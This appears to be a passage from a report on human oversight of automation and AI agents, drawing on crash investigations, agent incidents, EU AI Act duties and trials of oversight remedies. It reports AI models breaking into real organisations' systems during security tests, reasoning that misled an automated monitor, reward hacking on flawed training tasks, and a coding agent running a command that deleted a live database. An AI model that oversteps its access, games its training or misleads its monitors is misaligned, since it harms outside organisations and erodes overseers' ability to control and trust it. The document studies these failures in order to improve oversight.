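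The copilot at the controls saw a wrong airspeed for at most 61 seconds. In that time he pulled the nose up so far that the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the crew never realised they were in one. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The pilots had causal power, one of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for meaningful oversight, because the engines and control surfaces responded to them throughout. They lacked another condition, epistemic access. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. No message clearly showed that the speed readings disagreed, and a guidance display may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning also cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers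 then treated the readings it depended on as invalid. The pilots soon lost self-control, a third condition, in what BEA calls a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

This closely resembles the sudden takeover that Bainbridge described, but it isn't clear evidence of skill loss. The copilots had never trained in the air to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there, so they may have had little of this skill to lose. BEA more broadly criticised the industry's safety model for assuming that pilots would still recognise an approaching stall and know what to do, although they are unlikely to meet one more than a few times in a career after initial training.

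Other crews had also lost their airspeed readings, doubted the stall warning and failed to apply the correct procedure, but survived, so those mistakes don't make a crash inevitable. BEA recommended that regulators require pilots to regularly practice flying by hand near a stall, which would rebuild the skill without giving up the autopilot.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. Smart Cities Dive reports that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but that the software kept changing how it classified her and did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

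The operator was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). She had causal power through the brake pedal and steering wheel, and could have had epistemic access by looking up at the lit road, but she lacked self-control. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, gives her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also faults Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. She had been driving for only about 19 minutes, and Bainbridge expected even a motivated person's attention to fade only after about half an hour.

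Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, while its rival Cruise kept two. A second person might well have objected to the video, though nobody can know whether that person would have saved Herzberg. Uber reduced supervision before the car was capable enough to justify it. The software still couldn't cope with a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

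Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. When the company resumed testing that December, it also put two people in each car again, a change that came only after a death and was the reverse of link 4.

### Anthropic's security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, although it did have access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company and Irregular, the partner that built the tests, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the connection.

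The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and no person appears to have watched them live. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. For most evaluations, automated systems reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards, and the company's work on monitoring had overlooked third-party tests in particular.

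On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. This prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later, and within a day it found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Its AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff discovered in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

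Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. If people had spent five minutes on each of those, the review would have taken about 380 working years. People need automated review at this scale, even though an automated search had just missed an incident.

Staff could have stopped any of the runs but didn't know they needed to. The case is weaker evidence for link 2, because Anthropic had trusted an unchecked assumption rather than removed people who used to watch these tests.

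Anthropic also misjudged why the models had acted this way. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models read the evidence in a biased way and were willing to act recklessly to finish the task. When researchers replayed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 and made it clearer that the situation was real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

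The same written reasoning misled an automated reviewer, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. This supports the design of Claude Code's auto mode, which withholds an agent's explanations from the reviewer. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of the actions in that incident, but only 7% in another, where the attack looked like a normal exercise.

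Anthropic's account of its training adds some evidence for link 4. By spring 2026 the company was producing practice tasks for its models faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks for human review, but reviewers sometimes dismissed real flaws as false alarms. Models then kept training on tasks where they could score well by cheating. During a freeze that began in April and lasted about a month, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

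Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that invited cheating. In a simulation based partly on OpenAI's incident, that model attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did. This result would complete link 4, in which overloaded reviewers lead to flawed training and then to a more dangerous model. But the experiment used a concentrated set of bad tasks, and Anthropic found no single root cause for the real incidents. Biased reasoning also didn't become more common as training went on.

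Anthropic responded by tightening its controls, as did OpenAI, which paused some of its training that autumn. Anthropic suspended external tests until partners agreed to new rules, and built a monitor that can block an escape attempt, end the run and alert a person. The monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the old incidents, but the company built it after learning what to look for. So far Anthropic has mostly investigated itself, though it has signed an agreement giving METR wide access for an independent inquiry.

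### A deleted course platform

People can fail to stop an agent even while they are watching it. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his newsletter alexeyondata, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service on the night of 26 February 2026. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what already exists. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build everything again.

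He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent. He then told it to delete only the duplicates and copied the old file across for comparison. The agent put that file into use without his noticing. The file listed the live platform for his online courses, which shared the setup because he had overruled the agent's advice to keep the two projects separate. Sharing it saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. When the agent said it would remove the duplicates with Terraform's destroy command, the explanation sounded logical and he let it continue. The command deleted the course platform, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that he couldn't see and restored the data after 24 hours.

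Grigorev was on the loop and could step in, as he had already done once that evening. The only thing he didn't know was which file the agent was using. He would probably have found out if he had seen a list of what the command would delete, since an odd list had alerted him earlier. He blames himself for delegating these commands, which he says removed "the last safety layer". He now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself.

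He also switched on deletion protection, set up separate backups and had the system test daily that they could be restored. These measures will help even when he isn't paying attention. A similar accident at the hosting company Railway shows how much such protection depends on design. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that people who deleted a storage volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but an agent used a route with no such delay. Railway recovered the customer's data and extended the delay to that route.

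Neither case proves that agents are worse than people at this work, since an engineer typing the commands by hand could also have loaded the wrong file.

### How Waymo removed the driver

Driverless taxis are the strongest evidence that people can stop supervising a machine without making it more dangerous. Waymo, the largest American operator, began as Google's self-driving project. Google let employees commute in prototypes that still required them to watch the road. According to John Krafcik, a former Waymo chief executive, some of them napped, put on makeup or used their phones. The company gave up on designs that relied on a driver to take over in an emergency and tried to build a car that didn't need a driver.

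Waymo then removed the driver in stages. In 2017 it began running some cars around Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, though an employee rode along at first. It opened driverless rides to the public there in 2020, and later went through similar stages in San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Waymo (2026) reports that by February 2026 it had 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week.

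People still help driverless taxis remotely. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles. They advise the car in confusing situations but don't steer it, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). This makes them consultants on Feng and colleagues' scale. Only a special response team in the United States can move a stopped car. The Verge reports that the team does this by prompting the car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, and that Waymo had used this method only in training.

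We can't tell from the number of assistants how much help the cars need. Waymo's fleet drives a total of about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If each request took a minute, 70 assistants could answer up to 4,200 an hour, or one for about every six miles of driving, but they might also be idle most of the time. Waymo declined to give Senator Ed Markey the rate of requests per mile, calling it "not material", though it would be one of the most direct measures of link 1. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey, who wrote to the major operators in February, accuses the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency". A report from his office argues that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards when no safety driver is present. That seems right, because nobody in the car can correct bad advice.

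The crash record is much better documented. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars with benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, though this figure is less certain because such crashes are rare. The mileage was too small to establish the effect on deaths, since there is only a little over one death per 100 million miles on American roads.

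The researchers worked for Waymo, but an American safety regulator requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, so outsiders can check much of the data. A bigger limitation for the question of oversight is that the study compares Waymo's service, including its remote assistants, with ordinary drivers rather than with the same cars carrying a safety driver. The cars might have been safer still with an attentive person at the wheel. Even so, the result is strong evidence against any general claim that removing the human overseer makes a system more dangerous than the people it replaces.

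Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that cameras on its buses had recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses about 20 times. The fault had affected every car that met a school bus. Waymo issued a software recall, which changed every car at once.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI agents

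Waymo could judge whether it was safe to remove the driver because its cars do one narrow task, in places the company chooses. A general-purpose agent may repair a web page and then reorganise a payroll database, and success at the first task is little evidence that it will succeed at the second. Employers can narrow an agent's work in a similar way by giving it a single job with fixed permissions, such as updating the banners in an online shop, but they then lose some of the flexibility they are paying for.

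Failures on the road are also easy to count. A serious crash leaves damage, injuries and usually a police report, and dividing the number of crashes by miles driven gives a rate. Some of an agent's failures are just as obvious, as in Grigorev's case, but the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed the intrusions. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most silent defects even while looking at the code. Agents also have no natural equivalent of a mile, because one action may read a file and the next may delete a database.

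Outside reporting is also weaker for agents than for driverless taxis. Much of what the public knows about accidents with agents comes from people who chose to publish an account, as Grigorev did. Waymo's crashes enter a public record even if they make the company look bad, and a school district can film the company's cars with a camera on a bus, but few outsiders can observe an agent working inside a company's private systems.

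Gradual expansion is the easiest condition to meet because the developer controls it, but withdrawing people slowly is of limited use if nobody can measure what happens after each step. Anthropic, for example, introduced Claude Code's auto mode in stages but didn't publish a rate of harm across all sessions that could have shown whether each stage was safe.

### Accidents that oversight prevents

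Investigators start with an accident, so they mostly see oversight that failed. If Grigorev had refused the destroy command, he would have had little reason to write about that evening. A human review stopped an Anthropic agent's unauthorised fix, and the public knows this only because Clinton described it. Accident reports will therefore make human overseers look worse than they are. They will also make automation look worse than it is, because nobody investigates the flights on which an autopilot prevented a pilot's mistake.

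Accident reports also lack a comparison group, so they can't show on their own whether distraction makes accidents more likely. Suppose overseers were distracted in 80% of accidents. If they are also distracted 80% of the time when nothing goes wrong, distraction made no difference. If they are distracted only 20% of the time when nothing goes wrong, distracted overseers have 16 times the accident rate of attentive ones.

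Aviation fills part of this gap with confidential reports of near misses, which NASA has collected from American pilots and others since 1976. AI companies could go further, since their agents already keep logs. For each serious accident, a company could sample a hundred uneventful sessions of the same kind of work and check whether the user in each had been approving actions, watching or away.

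## Legal duties of human oversight and trials of ways to fulfil them

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants, assess people's credit or help to run critical infrastructure. This duty acts on link 2 of the loop, since a company may not withdraw supervision just because its system has become reliable. Whether this prevents harm depends on link 3, because the overseer must still be able to catch mistakes.

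### What Article 14 requires

The provider, meaning the company that develops a high-risk system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The safeguards must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

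- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the powers to override and interrupt are causal power, and understanding and interpretation are epistemic access. The list is weaker on self-control, since a programmer can know about automation bias and still approve the ninetieth prompt of the day without reading it. The list does not cover the overseer's intentions.

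A second article binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. Neither article specifies what share of errors an overseer should catch, so a company could formally meet the duty with reviewers who catch very few. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organisation chart and assume this is enough.

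The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each person would wrongly confirm 40% of false matches and their errors were independent, both would confirm 16% of them. That share would be higher if the same faces confused both people. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

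None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The National Law Review reports that this law came into force six days before the deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026* (2026) lists August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to slow progress in setting up national authorities. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, AI time horizons would grow more than 20-fold during the 16-month postponement for stand-alone systems.

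Software development isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the law barely affects link 4. Article 14 won't normally require an online shop to supervise its coding agent, or an AI company to have people review the code that trains its models.

### Can a legal duty make oversight worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume, without examining it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggested to him that people can't. He argues that the policies can then do harm, because an agency can justify a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and that person takes the blame when it fails. After the Tempe crash, for example, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, although the NTSB had also faulted the company.

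*Humanwashing* (2026) restates Green's critique and adds a legal example. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation might avoid granting them by having an employee sign off on each decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

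The obvious reply to Green is that a named overseer not only catches errors but also answers for the decision and gives the person it affects someone to appeal to. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a humanitarian aid allocation system that follows this principle. The system may rank people and queue cases for human review, but it may not reject anyone on its own. The final decision belongs to a person whom others can ask to explain it. *AllotNet* doesn't treat human oversight as a guarantee either.

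An appeal can work even where routine oversight fails. Suppose a benefits system rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. If 50 of those 100 people appeal, along with 5% of the other 900, the reviewer gets 95 appeals, 50 of which concern a real error. Errors are much easier to find when they make up 53% of the cases she reviews instead of 10%. She also hears from someone who knows the facts and badly wants the mistake corrected. But appeals do nothing for the 50 wrongly rejected people who don't file one, and they miss mistakes in an applicant's favour because nobody contests those.

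*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that it matters whether the affected person can understand, question and reshape the decision, as well as whether the official uses good judgement. Article 14 does not give affected people the power to do this, but deployers must tell them that a high-risk system is involved in the decision, which they need to know before they can question it.

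The reply to Green therefore holds only if the named person has the time and authority to change the outcome. A caseworker who must clear 200 files a day can't meaningfully answer for them, so the manager who set the quota should. Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is also too sweeping, since reviewers in the experiments on AI work caught between 13.6% and 59.6% of the errors. That spread supports his proposal that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

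### An inventory of remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list 23 mechanisms that could keep overseers effective, and recommend using several together. Their paper does not test the mechanisms. Most come from earlier research, much of it on tools simpler than AI agents. The two that the paper introduces remain untested.

| Category | Mechanisms | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Commit to a view before seeing the AI's; choose whether to see it at all; answer questions before approving; verify consequential actions explicitly | Randomised trials of the first three, with mixed results |
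| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do alone; review of finished batches; automated checks; interfaces that direct attention | Companies' tests of automated reviewers |
| Behavioural monitoring | Track review time; track disagreement with the agent; track requests for more information*; plant known errors; test whether the agent's style shifts as the user tires*; audit past decisions | Planted targets in baggage screening |
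| Training | Regular work without AI; practice in judging AI output; practice in noticing one's own lapses | Studies of pilots and doctors |
| Workload | Breaks; rotation between tasks; shifts | Detection that fell late in sessions |
| Role design | Overseers with expertise; overseers who don't benefit from approval; rewards for careful review | Better results from advanced programmers than from beginners |

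Even if breaks and shifts had kept all of Anthropic's testers as alert as they were early in a session, overall detection would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%.

The two untested mechanisms could take little extra work, because agents already keep logs. One checks whether reviewers request more information when the stakes rise, since a reviewer who never does has probably stopped reviewing. The other is more ambitious and checks whether the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as the user tires, which would be direct evidence for link 4. Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance instead.

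### Committing to a view first

People tend to anchor on an AI system's answer if they see it before they have formed their own. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to prevent this in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI system identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to commit to an answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

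| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forced pause or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The intervention more than tripled the share of participants who got the answer right when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Committing to an answer first did not produce significantly different results from waiting or clicking, so the benefit may come from any moment of independent thought. Participants found these versions more complex to use than the one that showed everything at once.

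The overall scores are almost equal because a forced pause or choice raised participants' scores by 19 points when the AI was wrong but lowered them by about 5 points when it was right, from an implied score of about 72% to about 67%. If people behaved the same way with a better system, the two effects would cancel out when the AI was right about 79% of the time. With a system that was right 95% of the time, the intervention would lower the overall score by about 4 points. These figures are rough, but they suggest that an employer who counts only correct answers will drop the intervention as AI improves. It could still be worthwhile where a wrong answer does serious damage.

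Later trials are less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made decisions with the help of a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example towards a pricier hotel with worse ratings. Without protection, they followed its recommendations 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two, so the trial detected neither a benefit nor a harm from the writing. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people in which three methods of forcing reflection failed in psychiatric risk decisions.

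The warning changed people's behaviour but did not make them more aware of the manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Article 14 requires providers to keep overseers aware of automation bias, but awareness may be the wrong aim if behaviour can improve without it.

Committing to a view can also entrench a mistake. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which 27 people answered first and the AI system then disagreed. The more confident they had been, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's answer, even after the analysis controlled for who was right. This resistance is useful only if confident people are more often correct, and confidence was barely related to correctness among the programmers who reviewed an agent's code.

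Before a programmer looks at an agent's repair, she could write down what it should touch. Writing the whole repair herself would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Before opening the script that clears abandoned carts, for example, she might note that it should delete carts older than 30 days and leave orders alone. A line that deletes orders would then stand out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends a forced pause when a programmer accepts a change, but notes that nobody has tested whether findings about short code suggestions apply to the larger changes that autonomous agents make.

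### Approving plans instead of actions

A user who approves one plan instead of ninety commands has more time for the decision, and the plan describes goals that she understands. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they engage with the plans. Approving plans addresses the part of link 3 that comes from tired or scattered attention.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about a plan make people examine it more closely. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

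The trial gives little reason to add either kind of question, although the paper's abstract recommends the questions about assumptions as the most effective. People who answered those questions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered the what-if questions, but no group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. After the researchers adjusted for the tasks and participants' traits, the results pointed the other way: the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high in the assumptions group as in the group without questions. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, which makes users' opinions a poor guide to what works.

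An agent can also carry out a sound plan badly, so plan approval is safer if software enforces the plan. If the programmer approves a plan that mentions only the table of abandoned carts, the system can refuse any command that touches the table of orders. This works even when she isn't paying attention, but someone has to define the limits, and an unexpected but harmless step will stop the agent.

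### Planting known errors

Planted errors let a company measure a reviewer's detection rate quickly. If she catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her detection rate is about 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. At a minute per action, reviewing those 50 takes her less than an hour. If one in a thousand ordinary actions is harmful, she would have to review about 50,000 of them to encounter 50 real errors.

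Airports have long done something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans that screeners examine. But the planted errors must resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the test. The company must also ensure that a planted error never takes effect, which Anthropic's experiment did by changing only the text of the prompt.

Measuring attention takes far fewer planted errors than restoring it. By the earlier calculation from Yan's data, reviewers would block only about 5% of unwanted actions if one action in fifty were unwanted, and a company would have to plant errors in one action out of ten to raise detection to about 24%. Short bursts of planted errors may be more efficient. In follow-up experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that brief periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets after they became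 rare again.

Planted errors could also weaken link 4. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not train on approvals without checking them against an independent measure of oversight quality. A reviewer's record of catching planted errors is one such measure, so a developer could discard her approvals from weeks when she missed most of the planted errors.

### Agents that ask, and reviewers that escalate

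A company can have the agent or an automated reviewer call people when needed, instead of asking them to watch everything. This accepts that people supervise less, as in link 2, and tries to keep their supervision for the cases that need it.

To ask good questions, an agent must notice when its instructions leave something out and ask a question that settles the matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) scores models on these two skills separately. Anthropic's usage records suggest that agents already ask often, since on the most complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. But an agent can't ask about a mistake it doesn't suspect, and bad incentives can lead it to ask for the wrong reasons. Cursor's agent learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits, because asking carried no penalty.

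A separate automated reviewer doesn't depend on how uncertain the agent is about its own actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which a monitor looked for agents that were covertly misbehaving. Passing only the flagged cases to a person raised detection by about 15% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This can work because the person clears false alarms, so the monitor can be set to flag more actions. Suppose it flags 500 of 10,000 harmless actions, and the person wrongly upholds 100 of these. The combined false-alarm rate is then 1%, compared with 5% for the monitor alone. The person has to check all 500, plus the flagged actions that really are harmful.

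The result comes from a test environment, where misbehaviour was presumably much more common than in ordinary work. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, people who received only the flagged actions let through 46% of the unrequested actions among them. This kind of arrangement cannot catch errors that the automated reviewer does not flag.

*LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey, concludes that when an agent hands over to a person, that person needs the relevant evidence, the proposed action and what remains uncertain, as well as the authority to pause, reject or resume the work. It treats the timing of escalation as an open question, because too many requests would make the review a formality.

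### Regular practice without AI

The most direct remedy for skill loss is to have people regularly do the work themselves. The law requires reactor operators to do this, and the BEA recommended more manual flying after the Air France crash. Mitchell and colleagues want the same for people who oversee AI agents.

Practice alone may not be enough to maintain doctors' unaided skill. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors still did nearly half of their procedures without AI after the AI system was introduced, yet their detection rate in those procedures fell. If the fall was real, the doctors may have needed feedback on what they missed, or longer periods without the system.

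What people practise also matters. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up reasonably well despite infrequent practice. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. For overseers of coding agents, the equivalent would be working out what a program does and where it might fail, and typing code is probably the least important skill to preserve.

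Practising without an agent sacrifices more output as agents improve. If an agent doubles a programmer's output, working without it one day in ten lowers her total output by 5%. If it multiplies her output by eight, the loss is almost 9%. A company under competitive pressure will be tempted to cancel those practice days around the time its staff have the fewest other chances to practise.

### When a machine checks the proof

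In mathematics, software can check a proof without relying on a reader's attention. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't check everything. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a formal language, and in 2014 software confirmed every step.

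A proof checker such as Lean breaks a proof into small steps and tests each one against fixed rules of logic. A short core program does the testing, so people can trust a very long proof without reading it, whoever or whatever wrote it. Tiredness and a persuasive style don't affect the result. For errors in logic, a proof checker almost eliminates the effect of link 3.

People still have to read the statement that the proof establishes. Suppose the online shop wants a guarantee that its refund program never pays back more than a customer spent. An agent writes the program and a proof that each refund is no larger than the original payment. The proof is correct and the checker accepts it, but a customer who is refunded in full twice still receives double what she paid. The proof should have established that the refunds for an order never total more than the payment. The checker can't detect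 this mistake because it has no access to the shop's intentions.

The same problem arises in pure mathematics, where a theorem depends on formal definitions that may not match what mathematicians mean by the words. A proof may also rest on an added assumption, although Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses. People still have to check the statement and its definitions. This part requires the most understanding, but it is a much smaller task than checking the proof, because a statement may take a page and its proof thousands.

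The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In response, the conference is trying out rules that require each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

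A good paper used to show both that its result was correct and that somebody understood it. An AI system can now help to establish correctness, so the conference requires a video as separate evidence of understanding. This evidence is imperfect, because an author could recite an explanation that an AI system wrote. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but the questioning would take up reviewers' time, and the public list already showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as each of the two previous conferences drew. A software team could similarly require someone to explain a risky change aloud before it merges, even if every test passes.

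### Fewer approvals or stronger ones

The remedies can support two policies. The first keeps human approval for a few decisions and leaves the rest to software. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue for it in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, saying that people who must approve every action end up rubber-stamping when the volume is high, and that oversight should depend on the stakes. The second strengthens human judgement wherever people use agents. Mitchell and colleagues lean towards it, although their inventory also includes ways to ration human attention.

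Suppose a reviewer has an hour a day to check an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day. She can spend 3.6 seconds on each action, or five minutes on each of 12. No realistic amount of training or rest would make 3.6 seconds enough for a proper review. If a glance catches 5% of harmful actions and a careful review catches 60%, reviewing only 12 is better as long as they together carry more than about 8% of the total risk. A company with a basic understanding of its own work should be able to pick 12 that do.

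The case for strengthening oversight throughout is that companies may pick the wrong 12. One of the attacks by Anthropic's models looked like a normal exercise, and Grigorev's destructive command looked like routine cleanup. People who see only a few escalated decisions also become less familiar with the ordinary work, which makes them worse at judging the exceptional cases, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

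These points don't justify asking people to approve everything, because people can stay involved in other ways. Each day, the reviewer could spend 50 minutes on the ten riskiest actions and ten minutes on two chosen at random from the rest, with no power to delay the agent. Over a year of 250 working days, she would examine 500 routine actions. If she found no harmful ones and could reliably recognise harm, the company could be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.6% of routine actions are harmful. That limit is useful for ordinary mistakes but far too loose for disasters, so the company would still need backups, delays on deletion and tight permissions for anything it couldn't undo.
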